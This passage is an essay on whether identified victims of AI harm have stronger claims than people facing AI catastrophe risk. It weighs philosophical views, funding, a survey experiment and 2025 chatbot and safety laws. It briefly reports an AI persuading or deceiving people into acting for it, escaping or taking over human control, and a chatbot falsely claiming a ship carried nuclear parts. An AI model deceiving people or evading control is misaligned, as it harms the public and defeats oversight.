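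In a one-to-one comparison, then, a cut in the risk of AI catastrophe of one in 10,000 or less gives a living person a weaker claim than most identified victims had to be spared their harm. A cut of one percentage point gives each living person a claim about as strong as Lipps's. This comparison covers only what people stand to lose, not redress. Lipps's claim now is for compensation, because nobody can give her back the five months.

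People whom police might wrongly arrest next year are in a different position. Suppose that American police make five such arrests in a year and each victim spends five months in jail. A random American's chance of being one of them is about one in 66 million, and the average loss is

150 days × 1/66,000,000 ≈ 0.2 seconds.

Some groups face a higher risk, but even at a hundred times the average risk, the loss is about 20 seconds. So, ex ante, a living person has a stronger claim to Arthur's ten minutes than to complete protection from a year of wrongful arrests. Someone who thinks ten minutes is too little to matter cannot appeal to next year's arrests instead, unless the victims' claims grow once we know who the victims are, or the ex post view is right to count their claims in full from the start.

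### Who can achieve which reduction?

Most donors can reduce the risk only slightly. If Shulman and Thornley are right about their programme, and its effect is proportional to its cost, Arthur's risk reduction of five in ten million would cost between $72 million and $360 million. A million dollars would then buy each person between two and nine seconds of expected life. Well-chosen AI research could achieve much more per dollar than the programme's average, and a poor grant would achieve nothing.

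Everyone on Earth gains these seconds, so in total a million dollars would prevent between 12 and 62 expected deaths. Whether that gives a donor a strong reason to pay depends on whether such tiny claims can be added up, as in Arthur's case.

An AI company might be able to make a larger difference, but how much depends on its rivals. If four companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, and one stops while the others carry on as before, everyone with 40 years to live gains 146 days of life expectancy. But if a rival hires the staff of the company that stopped and builds the same system a few months later, nobody gains anything. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers say they can't safely slow the race on their own and urge governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

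This does not excuse the company. Each person it puts at risk can ask it to stop, which is a stronger demand than asking a donor for money. Saying that someone else would have done it is a poor answer to a person the company is endangering, but it may be a good reason to ask governments for a rule that binds everybody.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 people who work at leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They say the world does not have these tools yet.

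Governments can probably achieve the largest reductions, mainly by changing how fast and how carefully companies build AI. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the risk about five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. The forecasters agreed that speed adds to the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. Suppose that a catastrophe that kills everyone has a 5% chance if progress is rapid and a 1% chance if it is slow. Moving from one to the other would give a person with 40 years to live

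14,600 × 0.04 = 584 days,

or about nineteen months. That is more than most of the identified victims lost, and everyone alive would gain it. Buying the same cut at the rate Shulman and Thornley assume would cost between 6 and 29 trillion dollars.

A slowdown also has drawbacks for the people it protects. Jones mentions an earlier paper of his in which fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality from other causes. If slower progress delayed cures that would have given the same person 584 days, the delay would cancel out the benefit of the slowdown. A sick person with two years to live might reasonably prefer rapid progress, since a catastrophe could take at most two years from them and a cure could add thirty. Living people's claims can therefore conflict, and a government that slows AI for everybody has to justify the delay to those who will die before a cure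 arrives.

No government controls every AI company, and a government that pays for safety by itself gives most of the benefit to people in other countries. Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They cautiously estimate that it would be worth $646 billion to Americans, which is less than the United States would spend if it paid alone. If several countries shared the cost, each could gain more than it spent. An American's claim is equally strong in both cases, but only the group of countries can meet it at a cost its citizens would accept.

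## Do people not yet born have weaker claims?

An AI catastrophe in fifty years would kill many people who are not yet born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people alive now can affect whether there are any future people, how many there are and who they are. Some future people, such as a baby due next month, will exist whatever anyone decides about AI today. Others will exist only if we decide one way, because a different decision would lead to different people being born. And if a catastrophe left no survivors, the people who would have been born after it would never exist.

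### People who owe their existence to a bad decision

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that must either use up certain natural resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. Such a large decision changes where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive children, and a different egg and sperm make a different person. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved the resources. The people alive then have hard lives that are still worth living, so the decision has not made any of them worse off. The non-identity problem is that the decision seems to wrong these people, but if an act is wrong only when it is bad for someone, the community seems to have done nothing wrong.

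The same problem arises with AI. Suppose that weak laws today lead to a permanent surveillance state that makes life harsh in 2200. The people living under it would owe their existence to those laws. Or suppose that in 2060 an AI system kills a woman born in 2040. It would be hard to argue that she has a complaint against the lawmakers of 2026, since stricter laws would probably have led her parents to have a different child or none. But she would have a complaint against anyone who failed to stop the system in 2055, because she was already alive then.

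Caspar Hare replies to Parfit by picking out victims by description. "The people of the twenty-fourth century" are worse off if the community uses up its resources, although the phrase refers to different people depending on whether it does. The ex post view picks out "the person who will die" in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes Parfit's objection that no familiar moral principle lets us infer a wrong from a fact about such a description. Hare's reply is also more limited than it may seem, because, as Martin (2024) points out in *Navigating Nonidentity*, Hare thinks we can have obligations to "my future child" without assuming that the particular child who is born has been wronged.

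Rahul Kumar does think the particular person is wronged. As a contractualist, he asks which policies people could reasonably reject. We work out what employers owe employees by thinking about what anyone in each position could object to, without knowing who they are. Kumar argues that we can do the same for future people. If a person in the position of someone living later could reasonably reject a policy, adopting it wrongs whoever occupies that position, even if they would not have existed without it.

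Martin tests this with a choice between two programmes for patients with a painful disease. Treatment A works better, but treatment B is cheaper and also helps. Each suits only patients with certain medical characteristics, so nobody could receive both. The general "future patient" does better under A, but the people who would get B have good reason to want it, because under A they would get nothing. Martin concludes that a description broad enough to give these people an objection to B misrepresents their interests. Corey Katz argues that contractualism avoids the non-identity problem without solving it.

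These objections weaken Kumar's account of who has been wronged, but it doesn't follow that using up the resources is fine. A few philosophers accept that conclusion. Many others conclude that an act can be wrong without being bad for anyone in particular. If so, people in the twenty-fourth century matter morally even if they have no personal complaint.

### Weak claims even if the unborn count fully

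In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran sets this problem aside by assuming that future people can have complaints just as living people can, and that our choices do not change how many of them there will be. She criticizes longtermism, the view that in many decisions we ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future.

In Curran's main case, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove the risk, preventing 5,000 expected deaths. An expensive treatment would almost certainly cure one patient who already has the disease. If either all of the 100 million will develop the disease or none will, the one patient has the strongest claim on both the ex ante and ex post views, as in her case of the ten dying patients. Curran argues that attempts to prevent extinction from AI are like this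 all-or-none version.

The 100 million people in this case are all alive, so the argument does not show that being unborn weakens a claim. People in the far future have weaker claims because we can do so little for them. Suppose that a safety law lowers a living person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000, and that only a hundredth of the effect lasts until 2150. The law adds about a day and a half to the life expectancy of someone today with forty years left to live, and about 21 minutes to that of a similar person in 2150. But if we could be sure of saving a household in 2300 by not burying waste under its future home, Curran's argument would give its members strong claims.

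Curran takes seriously the objection that her reasoning would forbid sensible precautions. For example, a volcano might have a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and the money to protect them could instead save one dying patient, Donald. Both the ex ante and ex post views seem to favour Donald, but a government that left the city unprotected would seem to fail in its duty.

She offers two replies on behalf of the ex post view. One is that a government can justify a whole programme of protection against floods, earthquakes and eruptions, because over many such projects it can expect to save lives. She admits that if a programme has only a 70% chance of saving anyone, the claims in its favour are weaker than Donald's, so his claim takes priority unless the claims for the programme can be added together. She also admits that this reply could justify useless projects because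 they belong to a successful programme.

Her other reply is that the chance of success can be low for different reasons. An evacuation plan works if the volcano erupts, and the chance that people will need it grows over the centuries. When we try to help people in the far future, we doubt whether our efforts will have any effect, and considering a longer period does not remove that doubt.

AI safety work could fall on either side of this line. A proven way of shutting down dangerous systems would be like the evacuation plan, since the only doubt would be whether anyone would need it. Research that might not make future systems safer has the same weakness as Curran's far-future projects, even if the danger is only five years away.

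Moreno reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter starting point, which rules out adding up claims and so requires finding the person with the strongest one. Since far more people will live in the future than are alive now, the worst-off person who will ever live has probably not been born, and neither, probably, has the person we could help most. The number of future people therefore matters even to someone who refuses to add up claims, because a larger number makes an extremely strong claim more likely.

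The low chance of helping such a person reverses this result. Moreno compares a ship carrying 1,000 people with a disease that threatens 1,000 people separately. We can lower the ship's chance of sinking by one in 1,000, or lower each person's risk from the disease by the same amount. Each effort saves one person on average, but the chance of saving at least one is 0.1% for the ship and about 63% for the disease. Moreno thinks that work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, resembles the ship, because its success or failure would affect all future generations together.

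Moreno therefore recommends concentrating on the near to medium term, but allows work on extinction risks if it has a high enough chance of success. In 2022, Moreno wrote that misaligned AI might well not affect anyone alive at the time. If the higher recent estimates of the risk are right, Moreno's reasoning supports AI safety work that can make a real difference, for the sake of people already alive.

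### The gun and the box

Curran and Moreno discount future people's claims because we can do little for them. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives a different reason for putting some people first: we may not know whether the others exist.

The cylinder of a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet has been spun. Someone must either point the gun at a person and pull the trigger once, or press a button that destroys an opaque box with a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either way, the chance of killing someone is one in six. Many philosophers would treat the options alike, but Zameska thinks a contractualist who takes the ex post view must press the button.

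On his account, contractualism is about justifying our actions to actual people. A position such as "the person in the box" is only a device for thinking about people we cannot identify, and has no moral importance if nobody occupies it. If the box is full, the agent can justify either choice, because there is a real person on each side. If the box is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person for nobody's sake, a risk that pressing the button never carries.

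This supports part of the preference for identified victims. When we know who a victim is, we know that somebody exists to whom we owe a justification, whereas a statistical victim may never exist. The victim's name matters only as evidence that the person exists. So Zameska's argument does not give Ted, the Californian facing certain death, a stronger claim than the 800 people the New York lottery will kill, because they certainly exist too. Nor does it favour a victim who is merely better known.

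Zameska answers several objections:

- **The difference is really between chance and ignorance.** He replies that the bullet and the box are both already in place, so the agent is equally ignorant about each. If a truly random device fired the gun instead, its target would still certainly exist.
- **The difference is really about concentrated risk.** Zameska imagines choosing between a high risk to one person who may not exist and low risks to many people who do. Someone worried about concentrated risk might choose the low risks, but his argument favours imposing the high one.
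- **Contractualism concerns what people could hypothetically accept, so it does not matter whether they exist.** He replies that the justification may be hypothetical but the people must be real, since otherwise we would owe justifications to people we know will never exist.
- **Contractualists should compare general rules, and a rule of tossing a coin would cause just as many deaths as one of always pressing the button.** Zameska replies that the coin would sometimes make the agent shoot at someone for the sake of an empty box. He says this would happen in about a sixth of cases, but the figure should be five in twelve, because the coin picks the gun half the time and the box is empty five times in six.

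In the hardest objection, the box has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people, yet Zameska's view still seems to require destroying it to spare one person a one-in-six risk. He replies that the principle he rejects applies only when expected losses are equal, and that the problem arises because contractualism does not add up different people's claims. He accepts that readers may see this as a reason to reject contractualism.

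The original case also has a problem. Zameska asks what happens if the box is empty, but the chamber may be empty too.

| | The chamber holds the bullet | The chamber is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **The box is full** | Either choice kills one person (1 in 36) | Only the button kills (5 in 36) |
| **The box is empty** | Only the gun kills (5 in 36) | Neither choice kills (25 in 36) |

Firing the gun can kill someone to protect a box that turns out to be empty, and pressing the button can kill someone to spare a person who was never going to be shot. These mistakes are equally likely. Zameska can say that the second is easier to justify because the agent was at least protecting a real person from a risk. This probably wouldn't matter much to the person in the box, who might reply that they were just as real.

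### Are the unborn in the box?

Zameska does not discuss AI, but his argument implies that people alive today are like the person facing the gun, because we know that they exist but not whether a catastrophe will kill them. The argument therefore gives Angela Lipps, whom police wrongly jailed, no priority over them. She may have a stronger claim for a separate reason, either because her harm was certain or because someone owes her compensation.

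The case of people who will live in 2100 resembles that of the box, except that the box is almost certainly occupied if humanity is very likely to survive that long. We cannot say who these people will be, but Zameska requires only that someone will exist then. So they have nearly the same standing as living people to object to buried waste or a surveillance state, if Kumar's answer to the non-identity problem works.

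Extinction is different because the box in Zameska's case is already full or empty when the agent chooses, whereas preventing extinction determines whether future people will exist. If humanity dies out in 2050, nobody will exist in 2100 to complain about missing out on life, and if it survives, the people of 2100 will have no such complaint. Martin notes that Scanlon's contractualism covers everyone who has existed, exists or will exist, which leaves out those who never will. On this view, people who are never born have no claims, rather than weak ones.

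Counting only people now alive removes one famous reason for treating extinction as uniquely bad. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction also destroys humanity's whole future. If only the living count, the difference between peace and the smaller war is much greater. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more. A shelter that could keep 10,000 people alive to rebuild civilisation would be worth 10,000 lives, and the generations that might follow would add nothing to its value.

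### How much is left if only the living count?

Even if people not yet born have weaker claims, the case for preventing a near-term catastrophe is largely unaffected. Shulman and Thornley argue that it doesn't depend on longtermism, and Jones's model, which ignores future generations, supports the same conclusion. Shulman and Thornley think governments should avoid the longtermist argument because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which no democratic government could impose.

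If only people alive today count, measures against a catastrophe in the 22nd century lose nearly all their value, because hardly any of those people would still be living. Measures against a catastrophe in 2060 lose part of their value.

Counting only the living can also weaken the case for caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die eventually and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for them.

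Suppose, to illustrate the reasoning, that a person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would give them 400 years if it went well and kill them immediately if it went badly. They would gain life on average as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 90%, because

0.10 × 400 = 40.

The case for launching now is weaker if waiting makes a launch safer. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Launching now gives a person 0.80 × 400 = 320 years on average. Someone with a 95% chance of surviving the delay would get 0.95 × 0.90 × 400 = 342 years by waiting, plus most of the ten years. An old person with a 40% chance of surviving it would get 144 years, plus a few from the wait. So the young have reason to prefer waiting, while the old and the ill have reason to want an early launch. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best launch date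 earlier. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

These results depend on superintelligence extending life enormously, which nobody can be confident about, and on treating hundreds of extra years as worth a high risk of losing the next forty. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people, though doing so may be part of the correct view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

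People born after superintelligence arrives would not benefit from its arriving ten years sooner, but they would lose the chance to live at all if haste led to extinction. Anyone who thinks future people matter, whether or not those people have claims, therefore has a reason for caution that Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

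## What happens when funders and lawmakers choose between the two?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company heads signed it. Critics replied that this focus would take attention, money and legal protection away from people AI was already harming. The dispute has continued since, and neither side relies much on identified victims like Angela Lipps.

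### Reasons for putting present harms first

Three academics and a Google vice president set out the critics' case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). They accept that AI could kill millions of people, for instance if somebody connected a faulty system to nuclear weapons, but they think it extremely unlikely that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity on its own. They argue that such a system would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have a reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy, from mines to data centres. Each step towards that point would give people a chance to intervene.

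Richards and colleagues also point out that researchers have documented harms such as surveillance and biased decisions, whereas forecasts of AI become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and academics can study only so many problems. Some rules may also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might stop one from escaping control, but it could also make the industry less transparent and help monopolies. They conclude that some research on extinction is worthwhile but that it should not be a global priority.

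Richards and colleagues' claim about probability has become less convincing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that an AI would not need robots if it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy, its skill at cyberattacks and its ability to speed up AI research. Richards and colleagues do consider manipulation, and recommend better defences against today's scams and falsehoods, but those defences might not work against a system far more persuasive than any scammer.

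They also compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which the infinite loss of going to hell outweighs any doubt about God. An infinite loss would outweigh everything else, however unlikely it was. But Charles Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, uses a finite loss, so the comparison does not apply to their arguments. They also cite asteroid defence, on which governments spend little because a strike is improbable. Judging by Chevalier's figures, though, that low spending may be a mistake.

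Richards and colleagues do not mention any individual whom AI has harmed. Many of the harms they discuss will fall on people nobody can name yet, such as voters who will believe a fake video. Their argument for putting these harms ahead of an AI catastrophe therefore applies as much to next year's wrongful arrests as to Robert Williams's. It depends on how certain the harm is, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely has no reason to accept it.

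Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) give more weight to justice in *AI and the falling sky*. The five ethicists compare warnings of extinction to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head and the hare starts a stampede. They distrust the people giving the warnings because AI companies have a financial interest in the technology and many other warnings come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members are mostly young, white and male.

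The harms Jecker and colleagues list fall on groups. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. About 90% of people in Mozambique have no internet access, so they are missing from the data developers use to build AI systems. Patients whom medicine already serves badly have a claim to fairer treatment whether or not anyone knows their names, and so do next year's patients.

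Jecker and colleagues also draw on ubuntu, an African ethic of community that may permit some partiality towards people alive today. This resembles Verweij's argument that communities should rescue their own members. Such partiality counts against sacrificing living people for generations thousands of years away, but a catastrophe in the next decade would kill living people too. Jecker and colleagues recommend taking that danger seriously alongside present harms. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they fear that present harms will look "trifling" beside the end of humanity.

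One of their arguments is that it would be inconsistent to halt AI development because it might end humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. But a government could answer this objection by doing more about nuclear weapons.

Some lawmakers have taken the critics' side. A committee of Britain's House of Lords said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse images, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

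### Reasons for refusing to choose

Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that the choice is a "false dichotomy" because present and future harms share causes. One cause is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. For example, an American health system wanted to give more care to patients with greater needs, and its software used past spending to measure need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. A much more powerful system with the wrong goal could do far more damage.

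Competition and weak accountability are the other shared cause, because they encourage organisations to use AI before checking it properly. Brauner and Chan's example is the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgement with risk scores in the name of efficiency. They propose public monitoring of large-scale computing, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects.

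This argument works better for some harms than for others. The face recognition software that led police to Robert Williams returned lookalikes, as its designers intended, and Robodebt's formula was simple enough for anyone to check. Research on making AI pursue the right goals would not have prevented either harm, but independent audits and human checks might have. The two sides therefore have more in common when they ask for laws than when they ask for research money.

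Brauner and Chan mention tens of thousands of Dutch families, but only as evidence of a shared cause. Their argument does not depend on what the families are owed.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend a chart that companies already use to rank risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They point out that a chemical company prepares both for spills and for the day when its whole business becomes unsustainable. It would not tell the executive responsible for one danger to stop talking because the other is more urgent. If there is not enough money or attention for both, they would like the two sides to debate that openly.

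A chart like this could help a government decide how much to spend on preventing each harm, but it leaves out most of what might give identified victims a stronger claim. It measures the impact on society as a whole, so one wrongful arrest counts for little, however badly it hurts the person arrested. It also ranks harms that may happen, so it doesn't account for the compensation Detroit owed Williams for a harm that had already happened. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender, do not regard people who warn of extinction as allies, and these critics would probably refuse to draw up a shared chart with them.

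Häggström argues that if the danger is real, calls to stop discussing it are misguided. He thinks the label "long-term" misleads people, because many experts expect the crucial advances within years. He used to defend AI safety by appealing to future generations, but now prefers to stress that "all of us, and our loved ones" could die. His argument is therefore about people who already have names, although he does not say that having a name strengthens anyone's claim.

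He also observes that the people who demand that the other side be quiet are overwhelmingly those who study present harms. The safety researchers he speaks to almost never object to work on bias or privacy. He belongs mainly to the safety side, so his impression may be partial. He sees both groups as natural allies against a third, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will delay the benefits of AI. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), NPR's guide to the debate, also describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

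### Stronger claims in 2025 and 2026

Both sides have since made their case more forcefully. In *The Problem*, which sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% within ten years became famous through this dispute, publicly supported him. According to Axios, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said that without better safeguards he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently.

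Axios compares Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison puts readers in the place of passengers, each facing a high risk, and does not rely on billions of future lives.

Lennard sees such warnings as a way of avoiding responsibility. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for the industry and notes that executives gave their warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly accuses technology "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

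Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people without a stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. But Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned.

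Alexander makes a good case that the warnings are sincere. But Lennard says her argument holds whatever the executives believe, and sincere warnings could still draw attention away from present harms. Finding out whether they do requires looking at the warnings' effects rather than the speakers' motives.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and dismisses the idea that AI will work it out by improving itself. This is another argument from probability, and it is hard to reconcile with the progress in AI-assisted research that Axios describes.

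The journalist Branko Marcetic gives the strongest examples of present harm in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He says that the American military's trust in an AI targeting tool was a major part of the decisions that led to the deaths of scores of Iranian schoolgirls. He also cites a CNN report that an analyst used a chatbot to write about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely wrote that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials realised the mistake.

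The schoolgirls were particular people, although Marcetic does not name them. Nobody died in the ship example, but it matters to Marcetic because a war between the United States and China might have turned nuclear and threatened humanity's survival. One of his best arguments for concentrating on present AI is therefore about an all-or-nothing risk to an enormous number of people. Unlike Hubinger, he thinks today's error-prone systems are dangerous enough to cause such a disaster.

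### Do warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms?

Häggström points out that the answer depends on whether the money and attention available for AI's effects on society are fixed. Suppose foundations spend 60 million dollars on reducing present harms and 40 million on preventing catastrophe, and warnings about catastrophe then raise the 40 million to 70 million. If the total stays at 100 million, funding for present harms falls by half. If public alarm raises the total to 140 million, funding for present harms grows by 10 million. Argument alone cannot settle which outcome is more likely.

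Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. After publishing their hypotheses, they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single style so that differences in wording would not affect the answers.

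Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

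| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

If warnings of extinction distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Only the 0.18 remained statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, and it is positive. Participants also rated present harms as likelier than catastrophe whichever headlines they read. Häggström mentions an earlier experiment by Friedrich in which reading about AI safety increased support for work on present harms.

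These results count against the idea that a reader who learns about extinction stops caring about bias. They are much weaker evidence about how a foundation or a parliament would act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open how institutions set their agendas and distribute money, expertise and regulatory attention. A participant can rate every harm highly, but a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two causes. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition and for AI policies, but none involved a budget. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for weeks of news coverage like that of September 2026.

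The evidence on institutions is older and weaker. Häggström cites a 2023 review that found that work on present harms gained attention and resources in the months after the extinction statement. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million, its largest to the group until then. But ChatGPT had made AI of every kind more prominent, and funders often decide on grants long before they announce them. The review cannot show what would have happened without the warnings, and it covers only one unusual year.

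If work on catastrophe takes money from other causes, the money may not come from help for the victims of AI. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, a leading defender of longtermism, concedes that it would direct resources away from the global poor. A donor influenced by him may stop funding malaria nets to pay for AI safety research, and might never have considered paying Dana's lawyer.

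Public anger about present harms may even help warnings of catastrophe spread. Fortune (2026) partly attributes the response to Coxon's resignation to this anger. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a similar warning in May 2023, he had little public opposition to AI to build on. By 2026 many Americans resented data centres. This explanation is plausible, though AI had also become much more capable in the meantime.

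### Laws with named victims and laws without them

Two kinds of AI law passed in 2025 can be compared. One regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to talk like a friend or partner. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, took his own life after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died in April 2025. Both families sued, and OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In September 2025 Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, and Raine's father, Matthew, testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

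California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a child, its chatbot must also remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

The other kind of law is meant to prevent catastrophes, though no such catastrophe had killed anyone when these laws passed. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on plans and incidents.

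| Date | Companion chatbots | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes a stricter bill, SB 1047 |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | |
| January 2025 | Senator introduces SB 243 | Senator introduces SB 53 |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | |
| May 2025 | New York adopts chatbot rules in its budget | |
| June 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; experts advise California on AI rules |
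| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | |
| September 2025 | California's legislature passes SB 243; parents then testify in Washington | California's legislature passes SB 53; Newsom signs it |
| October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 | |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act |

The dates only partly support the idea that the teenagers' deaths produced the chatbot laws. Setzer's death could have prompted SB 243, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. Raine was still alive when it was introduced, so his death could at most have helped it pass. The parents testified in Washington after California's legislature had voted, so their testimony could have influenced the governor's decision to sign but not the vote. Other events may have mattered too, such as the discovery in August that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations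 with children.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law without a named victim. Having one did not guarantee that a bill would become law, either. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have restricted which companion chatbots companies could offer to children. SB 53 had other advantages. Newsom had asked experts for advice after vetoing SB 1047, and the new bill followed much of it. It also demanded less of companies than SB 1047 had, and several of them were already publishing safety plans voluntarily.

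Richards and colleagues worried that governments can pass only so many laws. In 2025, California and New York each passed both kinds of law, which suggests that a law on catastrophe need not displace one on present harms. But two states are a small sample, and we can't know which other bills their lawmakers would have passed with the time they spent on these.

The laws differ in who can enforce them. SB 243 lets people sue a company for damages if they are injured because it broke the rules. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can bring a case over safety plans and incident reports. Garcia's campaign may explain the difference, but so may the nature of the harm, since a dangerous conversation has an obvious victim, unlike a missing safety plan. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more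 than a billion dollars of damage. Separate teenage suicides would not meet this definition, even if there were a hundred of them.

The AI agent incidents of 2026 have since given people who fear a catastrophe concrete events to cite. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists them alongside that year's warnings. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. If Congress passed such a ban, it would be hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of Coxon's warning or the anger about data centres that came before both.

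To measure how much a named victim affects legislation, a researcher would need to compare many states that considered similar bills, some after a local death and some without one. Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of sympathy, because a death can also show lawmakers what went wrong. Setzer's and Raine's deaths drew attention to what chatbots say to suicidal children, and lawmakers who respond to that information need not be biased towards identified victims. SB 243 came too late to help either boy and protects children whom nobody can name yet.
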